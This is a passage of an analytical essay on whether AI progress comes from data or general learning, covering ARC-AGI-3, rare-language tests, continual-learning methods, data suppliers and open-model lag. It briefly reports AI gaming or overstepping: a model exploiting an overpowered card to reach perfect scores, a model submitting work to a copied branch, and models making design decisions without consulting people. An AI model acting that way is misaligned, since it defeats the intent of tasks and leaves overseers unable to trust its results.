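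Other results suggest that models that scored badly already had much of the ability. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues changed the software around the models but not the models' weights. Their system makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it has observed, and use it to plan. The system scored 99% on the public games with Opus 4.8, using Fable 5 to retry games that went badly. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% in the standard setup to 95% with this system, and new training data can't explain the gain because the model's weights didn't change.

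But people supplied the method, and the public games are easier than the private ones. The foundation found that a method like this can suit some games and fail on others. With software from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another.

A system built specifically for the benchmark can also score high on hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, which uses another private set of games, with 72.56%. The best general models score about the same in the standard setup, so a high score alone isn't enough to show that a system is a general learner.

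The two explanations also overlap, because practice can teach a model how to learn a certain kind of task. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed this in 2023 with an invented language for describing rows of coloured circles. Some words named a colour, while others changed the row, for instance by repeating a colour three times. After seeing 14 examples, 25 people translated about 81% of new phrases correctly. GPT-4 got between 14% and 58% right, depending on how the researchers presented the task. A small network that had practised on many other invented languages, in which the words had different meanings, did about as well as the people.

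That network could learn a new language of this type from 14 examples, but could do almost nothing else. Its training data covered this kind of problem but not the particular rules it had to learn. Practice on generated games could have prepared models for ARC-AGI-3 in the same way. The models would then really be learning each new game from a few dozen actions, but the skill might not extend to tasks of a different form.

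Researchers need tasks less like the benchmark to find out how far the new ability extends. In one example from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, the original Slay the Spire has been popular for years, and players have written a great deal about it. shash42 argues that a useful test has to keep changing in ways developers can't predict. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the new ability impressive but considers its robustness the key unknown. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

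The results count against a strong version of Patel's argument, that models can do only what their developers have specifically trained them to do, because each game had new rules and the models worked them out. The results don't rule out a weaker version, that developers had to specifically train the models to work out rules of this kind.

### Whether ARC tests visual priors

Some researchers think that ARC scores reflect perception more than learning. A person looking at the screen immediately sees shapes, walls and gaps. A model in the official test receives the screen as text, with a number for each of its 4,096 cells, and must identify a block of eights as one object before it can infer what the object does. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that this step, not planning, is the main limit on models' performance on ARC-AGI-3.

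People would probably lose much of their advantage if they had to play from the same list of numbers. In the platform game described earlier, Dubey and colleagues found that masking the visual cues about objects slowed people about elevenfold, even though they could still see the screen. If so, the gap in March was partly a gap in priors, and it is weak evidence of how quickly a model would learn something that doesn't depend on sight.

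The foundation disagrees that perception is the limit. It cites Opus 4.6, which went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when given a hand-made strategy, while still receiving the same text. This shows that the model could extract what it needed from the numbers with the right guidance. But guidance can include help with perception. Zeng and colleagues divide the problem into turning cells into objects and finding the rules that move those objects. Their software helps with both, so we can't tell from their overall score which part was harder.

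If perception was the main obstacle, the rise since March may be due more to better perception of grids than to faster learning. Perception could have improved through general training on images and code or through training on ARC-like screens. A good test would give people and models the same games in several forms, including one that people find as hard to perceive as models do.

### Rare languages and odd programming languages

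Language tests don't require vision. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues asked models to translate Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The learner gets a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list of about 2,000 entries and about 400 translated sentences. The researchers scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how much its letter sequences overlap with those of a reference translation.

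One person who studied the same material scored 51.6 translating into English and 57.0 translating into Kalamang, while the best models of the time scored 44.7 and 45.8. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could hold the whole book in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person. A few hundred pages is tiny compared with pretraining data, so this is a strong result for in-context learning.

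It is less clear that the model learned the grammar. Later in 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the parts of the book separately and found that nearly all of the benefit came from its example sentences rather than its explanations. A conventional translation model trained on the same sentences did about as well. The human comparison also rests on a single learner, who was used to reading about linguistics. Tests like this also become less reliable over time, because the grammar book and discussions of the benchmark are online and later models may have trained on them.

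Models did much worse with obscure programming languages. EsoLang-Bench, from early 2026, sets simple programming problems in languages designed as jokes or curiosities. One of them, Whitespace, uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Leading models solved 85% to 95% of comparable problems in ordinary languages but only 0% to 11% of these. Including worked examples in the prompt made little difference.

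This benchmark has no human baseline, so it can't show a gap in sample efficiency between models and people. The results seem to support Patel, since the logic of the problems stays the same while the amount of training data changes, but the languages are also hard by design. Even simple arithmetic can take a long string of symbols in which one mistake breaks the program, and most professional programmers would struggle too. The tested models also came before those that passed ARC-AGI-3. A fairer test of Patel's example would have models and a group of programmers learn a newly invented language with ordinary syntax from the same manual.

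| Test | What the learner gets | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Only the responses to its own actions | 42% of attempts finished a public game | 0.5% in March 2026, 100% in November with the adapted setup |
| Invented language (Lake and Baroni) | 14 examples | 81% correct | GPT-4: 14% to 58% |
| Kalamang, into the language | Grammar book, word list, about 400 sentences | 57.0 | 45.8 in 2023, about level with the person in 2024 |
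| EsoLang-Bench | Instructions, sometimes with worked examples | Not tested | 0% to 11% in early 2026 |

Models have matched or passed people on the two tests in the table that have both a human baseline and a result from a later model. Developers had time to prepare for both tests.

### In-context learning as the fair comparison

These tests matter to the larger dispute because some people think they, rather than token totals, measure the right thing. Charlie O'Neill takes this view in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, arguing that the figure measures "the wrong loop". O'Neill calls pretraining grotesque for its power use and its thousand rollouts per task.

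Training is the slow outer loop, and the model's response to a new prompt is the inner loop. A person who learns a board game in ten minutes also relies on a slow outer loop, which is evolution and childhood. If we don't count evolution and childhood when we measure how quickly the person learns, O'Neill's argument implies that we shouldn't count pretraining for the model.

By this measure, the gap for ARC-AGI-3 has closed, and for the best models it has reversed. GPT-6 Astra needs about half as many actions as the median successful player. This also bears on the fourth claim, that general learning has improved little, because in-context learning on unfamiliar games improved greatly within 2026, whatever combination of training caused it.

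The comparison is fair for a task that fits in one session, but less fair for skills that take people months to learn, because a person's inner loop has no clear end. Someone who plays 50 of these games will be better at the next one and will still be better a year later, whereas a model that plays them in separate sessions starts each game as it started the first.

### Moving what a model learns into its weights

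Patel makes a similar objection in another June 2026 essay, on the next training paradigm, arguing that a model can keep and build on what it learns in context only if that learning reaches its weights. Researchers call the ability to keep learning in this way continual learning.

Patel had argued this at more length in an earlier essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel compares users of language models to a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong for the next pupil to read. No amount of written advice would let a pupil play well at the first attempt. Patel also describes writing an essay with a model. Its suggestions become good after about four paragraphs of corrections, but it loses everything it learned about his style when the session ends.

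Mowshowitz doubts that written notes are so weak. A prompt can hold hundreds of thousands of words, a user can include past corrections in it, and a model can build tools for its later sessions to use. Patel complained that a coding model undid a hard-won improvement because the software had shortened the conversation to a summary that left out the reason for the improvement. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason into the code. The ARC results partly support this reply, since models now summarise their own experience well enough to get through a whole game. But a game takes a person at most 20 minutes, while a job involves years of accumulated detail, much of which people could not write down.

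Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the difference is one of degree. In Greenblatt's view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but they are improving at both. Learning less from each adjustment means models are less sample-efficient than people at learning at work, which is where Patel thinks sample efficiency matters most.

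In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models the same invented facts either in the prompt or as training examples. Models generally drew more conclusions from the facts when they were in the prompt. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, but answers it easily when the sentence is in the prompt. The training results improved when the researchers first had a model write out such conclusions and added them to the training data.

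*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), led by Adam Zweiger and Jyothish Pari, measured the same effect with short passages of text. Before training on the passages, a model with 7 billion weights correctly answered 32.7% of questions about them without seeing the text. Training on the passages raised this only to 33.5%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write useful training notes for itself. After training on its own notes about a passage, it answered 47.0% correctly. The notes restated what the passage implied, so the improvement required no more human text. But when the model trained on one passage after another, it began to forget the earlier ones.

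*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, published by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues in January 2026, uses in-context learning directly as a teacher:

1. The model sees a request without any help and writes an answer.
2. A copy of the same model sees the request together with an expert's demonstration, and gives its own probability for each possible next word in that answer.
3. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards those of the copy.

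At each token, the method reduces this quantity:

KL( p(next token | request) ‖ p(next token | request and demonstration) )

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It reaches zero when the model behaves the same without the demonstration as with it, meaning the lesson has moved into the weights. Because the model trains on answers it wrote itself, its other abilities change less. The model learned new skills better than one that only imitated the demonstrations, forgot much less, and could learn several skills one after another.

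The method depends on how well the model already learns in context, so the recent gains on tests such as ARC-AGI-3 should make it more useful. It doesn't yet resolve Patel's objection, because the researchers trained on a whole dataset of demonstrations for each skill, while a new employee would get only a few demonstrations.

In *Doc-to-LoRA* (February 2026), Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, tried to avoid a separate training run for each document. It trained a second network to read a document and produce a small set of changes to a language model's weights in a single step. The language model could then recall a specific detail from documents more than four times as long as its prompt could hold, without having them in its prompt. The second network needed a lot of training before it could do this for any document, so the method moves the training to an earlier stage, much as pretraining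 does for in-context learning. Recalling a detail is also far easier than acquiring a skill such as playing the saxophone or keeping a company's accounts.

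## What AI companies buy, and how quickly rivals catch up

AI developers keep paying large numbers of experts for demonstrations, and Patel treats this as evidence that models still need a great deal of data for each skill. If a few demonstrations could give a model a lasting new skill, developers would have little reason to keep buying more. Developers who fall behind also catch up within months, according to Patel, who takes this as a sign that progress comes mainly from data.

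### Demonstrations, rubrics and practice software

Developers buy expert demonstrations, RL environments, and scoring guides called rubrics. A rubric lists what good work must contain and how much each item is worth, so another model can score work that has no single correct answer, such as a legal memo or a market report. Some suppliers now sell all of these together. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, bought the start-up Deeptune in July 2026. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reports that Mercor's experts write tasks and rubrics, while Deeptune builds copies of programs such as Excel and Slack for models to practise in.

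Simpler environments are cheap. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a working imitation of a website such as DoorDash often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train a model to use the web. At that price, the total would be somewhere between $4 million and $20 million.

### How a banker's spreadsheet becomes training data

*OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, October 2025) described a secretive OpenAI project called Mercury, in which more than 100 former investment bankers were writing prompts and building financial models for $150 an hour. The financial models are spreadsheets that project a company's income, debts and cash.

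Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then took tests on financial statements and modelling, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Taps 100+ Ex-Bankers for 'Project Mercury' to Train AI*. Those hired built spreadsheet models of mergers, stock market listings, restructurings and leveraged buyouts, in which a buyer acquires a company largely with borrowed money. The Decoder reports that outside vendors did the recruiting and that each person built one model a week.

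OpenAI has not explained how it trains on this work. It could use the finished spreadsheets as demonstrations, or use the prompts for reinforcement learning, with a grader that checks whether the balance sheet balances and the debt payments match the available cash. Reinforcement learning could get more from each spreadsheet, because a developer can create new tasks by changing the interest rate or purchase price and recalculating the answer.

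At one spreadsheet per person per week, 100 people would produce about 5,000 a year. If they all worked full time, they would earn about $31 million a year in total. Mercury roughly fits Patel's figure of at least hundreds of experts per skill if junior banking counts as one skill, but not if work on mergers and work on stock market listings count as separate skills. The number of experts is also a poor measure of how much data a model needs, since a developer might hire many people part-time to get a variety of styles.

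### A week of work for one task

Mechanize, a San Francisco company that sells programming tasks to the leading developers, has published a detailed account of how it makes them. One engineer produces a task in about a week:

1. The engineer looks for something that current coding models do badly.
2. The engineer writes a prompt and an automatic grader, which combines ordinary software tests with a rubric for a model to apply.
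3. Leading models attempt the task, and the engineer reads the records of their attempts and corrects the grader. This usually takes the most time.
4. The engineer explains why the models fail, to show that they lack an ability and that the task itself isn't at fault.

Mechanize then bundles tasks into environments, so a whole environment takes longer than a week. An ideal task also has several sources of difficulty. For example, a model might have to question a simulated colleague to find a subtle display error. New engineers usually make their tasks too easy, and the company advises them to make their first idea ten times harder.

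The account gives an example of a bad task, in which the prompt told a model to submit its finished work to the project's main branch, the official version of the code. The model copied the project and submitted its work to the copy's main branch. The grader checked only the original project and gave the work a zero. Training on that score would have taught the model little about programming.

Mechanize's engineers write little code themselves. They mostly direct coding models, which write the features, the tests and the analyses of other models' attempts. Models therefore already produce part of the expert data, though a person still decides what to test and whether the grading is fair.

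### What suppliers earn and what developers spend

The largest suppliers include Surge, Scale AI and Mercor. All three are private, so most revenue figures come from leaked documents or the companies' own statements. TBPN Digest (2025) gives 2024 figures for Surge and Scale, and *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives a 2025 figure for Surge. The news site The Information saw Mercor's financial documents for the first half of 2026.

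| Supplier | Period | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | TBPN Digest |
| Surge | 2024 | More than $1 billion | TBPN Digest |
| Surge | 2025 | $1.4 billion | Moreau |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | The Information |
| Mercor | June 2026, annualised | $2 billion | Lazarus |

An annualised figure multiplies one month's revenue by twelve, so for a company growing this fast it is much higher than what the company has earned in a year. Scale's business has also changed since 2024. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, according to Palazzolo and Weinberg's *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*, and other suppliers moved in to serve Meta's competitors. The industry does earn billions a year, as Patel says, but these figures are still well below the tens of billions forecast in the essay as coming soon.

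About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the leaked documents. That would be about $410 million for the half-year. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts get paid to train models. Divided among five million people, $410 million would be about $80 each. At Mercury's rate of $150 an hour, the same amount would pay about 2,600 people to work full time for six months.

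Developers' spending on environments is harder to establish. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, but it may have spent more or less than that.

AI companies spend far more on computation than on data. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, mostly for research and training. The data vendors Surge and Scale together earned about $1.9 billion that year from all their customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

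For a single difficult task, however, labour may cost more than computation. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, that each uses 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If developers use the task in five training runs, the computation costs $2,400. At $2 per million tokens, which may be closer to what a developer pays to run its own chips, it would cost $320. Mechanize advertises engineering salaries of $300,000 to $400,000, so a week of an engineer's work costs about $5,800 to $7,700 before overheads and profit.

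### Why companies buy data one skill at a time

Companies might still buy data for each skill even if training carried over widely, because customers pay for reliability. Suppose a model has learned most of accounting from practice in other subjects, and gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time. It would finish the whole job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. If direct practice raised its accuracy to 99% per step, it would finish without a mistake about 90% of the time. Direct practice is also cheap compared with computation. A full year's pay for Mercury's 100 bankers would be less than half a percent of what OpenAI spent on computation in 2024.

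Companies also pay for information that general ability cannot supply. Foody distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards, which new employees also have to learn. Mercor expects this part of its business to grow. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of general-purpose models, but it forecasts that their share will fall below a third by 2030 as other businesses buy its services.

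Some of the spending goes towards testing, because developers use Mechanize's tasks to evaluate models as well as to train them. A developer that wants to know whether its model can do an accountant's job needs accounting tests, even if the model's training on other tasks carries over well to accounting.

We therefore can't infer much from rising revenue about how much data each skill takes. Revenue depends on the number of skills, the number of tasks bought for each one and the price of a task. Foody counts more than 800 US occupations with workflows on which nobody has yet evaluated models. If developers bought tasks for twice as many occupations, spending could double even if each occupation took fewer examples than before. To test Patel's claim, we would need to know how many tasks a model needs to reach a given standard in a new occupation, which developers don't publish, and whether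 that number falls with each generation of models.

The content of the tasks supports Patel's view better than their cost does. One failure that Mechanize likes to see is a model writing messages directly into a web page when the rest of the program stores them separately for translation. Another is a model making an important design decision without consulting the people it works for. A competent new programmer would copy the surrounding code or learn the rule from one comment by a colleague. A model would probably learn from the comment too, but only for that session, so AI developers pay for graded practice to make the habit permanent.

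These habits are broadly useful, though. Checking with colleagues before a major decision helps in almost any office job, so a developer might buy tasks that teach it because it expects the lesson to carry over to other work. Amodei gives this rationale for Anthropic's practice environments.

Research on computer use also suggests that the choice of practice matters. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research build simulated applications for models that operate a computer. They conclude that the benefit of an application depends on how much realistic behaviour it contains, whether it targets an interaction the model gets wrong, and whether it improves along with the model. Targeting would matter much less if any practice taught general competence. But it would also help a learner with good transfer, just as it helps a student to work on weak subjects before an exam.

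Suppliers stand to profit from the idea that every occupation needs its own data. A job listing for Mechanize names Patel among its backers, so he has a stake too. The narrow job listings he cites are real, but suppliers' forecasts of how much data developers will need are weaker evidence than what developers have bought.

### How far open models lag behind

Patel's argument from competition concerns open models, whose weights anyone can download. The essay relies on Epoch AI's estimate that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. This estimate is still Epoch's latest across all subjects, and it is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

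For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It tested significance by repeatedly drawing random samples of the benchmark results and recalculating the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

This rule favours the open models, because one with a slightly lower score can still count as level. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the gap suggests a lag of about seven months.

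More recent estimates for single subjects are also nearer to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a lag of 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Epoch's general estimate instead rose from three months in October 2025 to four.

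Benchmarks probably make followers look better than they are. Epoch points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the real lag may be longer than any of these figures. Lambert (2026) objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which abilities the followers have matched.

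Rivals are catching up in commercial work as well as on test scores. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue. Even a lag of seven months is short, so Patel's premise holds reasonably well.

### Whether a short lag points to data

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that rivals can copy data by distillation, since anyone can send requests to a public model and train on its answers. They can't copy its training settings or design details that way. If those drove progress, Patel argues, catching up would be harder than it has been.

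The weakness in this argument is that distillation copies gains from better training methods as well as from better data. Suppose a developer invents a training method that lets its model solve harder physics problems without any new data. A rival that trains on the model's solutions can gain much of that ability without ever learning the method. Rivals could therefore stay close behind even if all of the leading developers' advances came from better algorithms.

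Training methods also spread quickly by themselves. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 and hid their full reasoning from users, which made it hard to copy. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model of similar ability, and published its training method. DeepSeek had also trained a version that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, without demonstrations of reasoning. The web contains many answers from OpenAI's models, so that version's pretraining text may have included some, and distillation could have helped indirectly. Still, a change in training method was central to this advance, and a rival matched it about as quickly as the catching up that Patel attributes to copied data.

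Researchers who change employers can also take with them knowledge of which ideas worked and which failed, and knowing the failures could save a rival a lot of computation. Nobody has measured how much this helps rivals catch up. Methods can also leak. Lazarus reports that in March 2026 hackers took an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor, including records of how Meta builds its reinforcement learning systems.

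Followers can also buy data from the leaders' suppliers. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, which develops open models. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and seek more customers there, including Chinese developers. If purchases like these explain much of how followers catch up, Patel would be right that data is important but wrong about how it spreads.

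One pair of models in Epoch AI's data shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the index, close to the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out nearly six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation to train, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Distillation could explain the difference, because a follower's total leaves out the computation used to train the model it copies, but so could six months of better methods or better-chosen text.

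A better test would compare how far followers lag on work that is easy to copy and work that is hard to copy. A rival can cheaply collect a model's answers to millions of short questions, but complete records of long tasks cost much more. If distillation explains most of the catching up, followers should be further behind on long tasks. The AI Security Institute found a somewhat longer lag on extended hacking exercises than on its 70 tests of narrow skills, according to Clark. This fits Patel's account, but followers may also do worse on long tasks because they have less computation for reinforcement learning.

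## Where models are strong and where they are weak

Models' strengths and weaknesses give some support to both explanations of progress. If progress comes mainly from data, models should be strongest where developers have the most text and practice tasks. If models have become better at learning in general, they should improve at everything together, including subjects that no developer worked on.

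### Code, mathematics and laboratory science

People call AI ability "jagged" because models do some very hard tasks well and fail at easier ones. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that this unevenness follows the supply of data. Early language models could write recipes, suggest gifts and summarise news because the web is full of such text. They were bad at programming and mathematics because good examples were rare and developers had hardly begun to pick them out.

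Models improved quickly at programming once developers targeted it. Von Werra counts 28 million public code projects, and the sites that host them also keep earlier versions and programmers' discussions. A model can therefore learn how people find and fix mistakes, as well as what a finished program looks like. For mathematics, developers searched the web again for university exercises and similar material. Alibaba collected up to a trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-Math, including synthetic text.

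Training data for laboratory science is harder to get. Papers report results but leave out most of the failed experiments, changes of plan and arguments with colleagues. Developers can't easily generate this material either, because checking a claim about a chemical may require an experiment. Von Werra expects models to remain weak at science until someone records how the research is done.

The order in which these abilities arrived fits the data view, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Von Werra attributes progress in programming to plentiful data rather than well-structured problems, but programming has both. Computers can also check programs and calculations automatically, which makes reinforcement learning much easier. To tell these causes apart, we need a domain that has one of these advantages without the others.

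### Tasks a model can repeat a thousand times

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them. Wei also notes that tests that are hard to score rarely become popular, so part of this pattern comes from how researchers choose benchmarks. A list of solved benchmarks therefore overstates how much real-world work models can do.

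Computer use doesn't fit Wei's rule well. It is easy to check whether a model ordered the right item from a website, but in June 2026 Patel wrote that models were improving much more slowly at such tasks than at code or mathematics. Patel's explanation, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can copy it, reset it and run many attempts at once.

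Programming meets these conditions. A developer can take a software project with a missing feature and give a thousand agents an identical copy each. An online shop would detect the bots and block them. Its stock and prices also change between attempts. These changes distort GRPO's scores, because it scores each rollout against the others in its group. If the shop sells out halfway through, the later rollouts fail whatever the model does, and training penalises actions that didn't cause the failure.

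Developers can get around the problem by building copies of popular websites and programs, but Patel says this still takes a lot of labour. No one can build a realistic copy of an election, a court case or a new business. Their outcomes may also take years, and nobody can rerun those years with one decision changed.

Patel grants that computer use could lag for other reasons. Models see less high-quality visual material than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Andrew Ng also suspects that the way models turn images into tokens is part of the problem. He says in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that it "still seems like a hack".

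Models improved at computer use later in 2026. OpenAI emphasised this ability when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of work in ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

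Patel had expected rapid progress once models could program well enough to build the copies themselves, so these scores don't count against his explanation. OpenAI's next step also fits it. *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes the company's work with a maker of contract software to turn its customers' workflows into training tasks. But GPT-6 Astra was already on sale when OpenAI announced the project, so the project doesn't show what improved the model. Better vision or better planning could also have raised the scores. It would help to compare the model's performance in programs that developers have copied for training with its performance in programs that nobody has copied.

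Dario Amodei has said that a model trained on short prompts may get worse on long ones. Patel takes this as another hint that models learn narrowly, and asks why skill would carry over from office tasks to building a company if it doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones. The inference is weak, as Patel partly admits. A model may do worse on long prompts because of how the network represents each word's position, which has little to do with whether it can apply a skill in a new setting.

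### One factor behind many benchmarks

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, far above its 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. That doesn't prove it is worse at using a computer, because the designers of each test decide how hard to make it. Epoch AI's index tries to solve this problem by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

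expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores about 50%, and a model whose ability is far above it scores nearly 100%.

Epoch AI also calculates the index for individual subjects. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. If both subjects advance at the index's usual rate of about 14 points a year, the model's six-point gap between them equals about five months of progress. By this measure, the leading models are only moderately uneven across subjects.

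The method assumes that one number can describe a model, and a good fit alone doesn't prove that. Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models, and models that did well on one kind of test usually did well on the others. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Epoch AI's summary gives 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

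Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the common factor directly, using principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Missing scores had to be estimated from similar models, which may have made the common factor look stronger.

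A much smaller second component separated models that were good at long practical tasks, such as Anthropic's Claude models, from models that were good at vision and very hard mathematics, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. The component was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on programming agents. That focus had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger common factor, which accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five well-known tests. In tests of human intelligence, the equivalent figure is usually 40% to 60%. Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four tests. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of variation that a common factor would account for on average if the scores were unrelated, given so few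 models.

| Period | Models | Share explained by the common factor | Share expected from unrelated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | About 70% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | Under 50% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | Under 50% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | About 60% |

Krakauer reads the fall to 64% as a sign that reasoning models have become more specialised, but warns that four models are too few to confirm it. With so few, random numbers would give nearly the same result, as the last column shows. Models were also scoring close to the maximum on several of the tests by then, which leaves only small differences between them and lowers the correlations. The two middle periods are more informative, and the common factor was clearly real in both.

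### What a common factor can show

A strong common factor is compatible with no transfer at all. Suppose developers add separate data for law, programming, medicine and so on, and each kind of data helps only its own subject. Newer models have more data of every kind, so their scores rise everywhere. Suppose this spreads the models' scores on each test with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the developers' separate choices in each subject add an independent spread of 5 points. The correlation between any two tests is then:

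15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.90

If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the common factor accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variance. For five tests and a correlation of 0.90, that is 92%, about what Krakauer found. If we instead compared many models released at the same time with equally large budgets, the 15-point spread would disappear and the common factor's share would fall towards one fifth.

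A weakness of Epoch AI's data is that some benchmarks include models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The older models do worse on any test, so scores on any two tests will correlate. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce about the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves results on all of them. In the "contingent" one, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want them all.

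The common factor still helps predict how a model will do on another test of the usual kind, and it shows that models have advanced in more than one or two subjects. But learning why the scores rise together requires changing the data in one subject and measuring the effect on the others, as the controlled transfer experiments did, or using a test that developers are unlikely to have prepared for.

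### A board game that few people play

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested models on Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The models got the rulebook, the list of cards and the map, and could play up to 30 times. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so the models could use the earlier ones to experiment and take notes.

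In a card game where the deck serves as the player's health, resources and remaining time, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored far below an expert's 20 out of 21 and showed no improvement after 30 games. Both lost 2.1 a round to fatigue, the game's main form of damage, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few of the possible starting decks, although the choice of deck can double the best achievable score. A guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 points, though a more specific guide that Epoch AI wrote later helped more.

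These models started a little better than those of the previous year, but they were no better at learning from their own games. The better start suggests a modest general gain, since developers had little reason to train for this game. In July, Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what they had been trained on.

That conclusion did not last long. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 later became the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Even if their developers have added similar games to the training data since July, a model that improves between its first game and its tenth is learning from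 experience.

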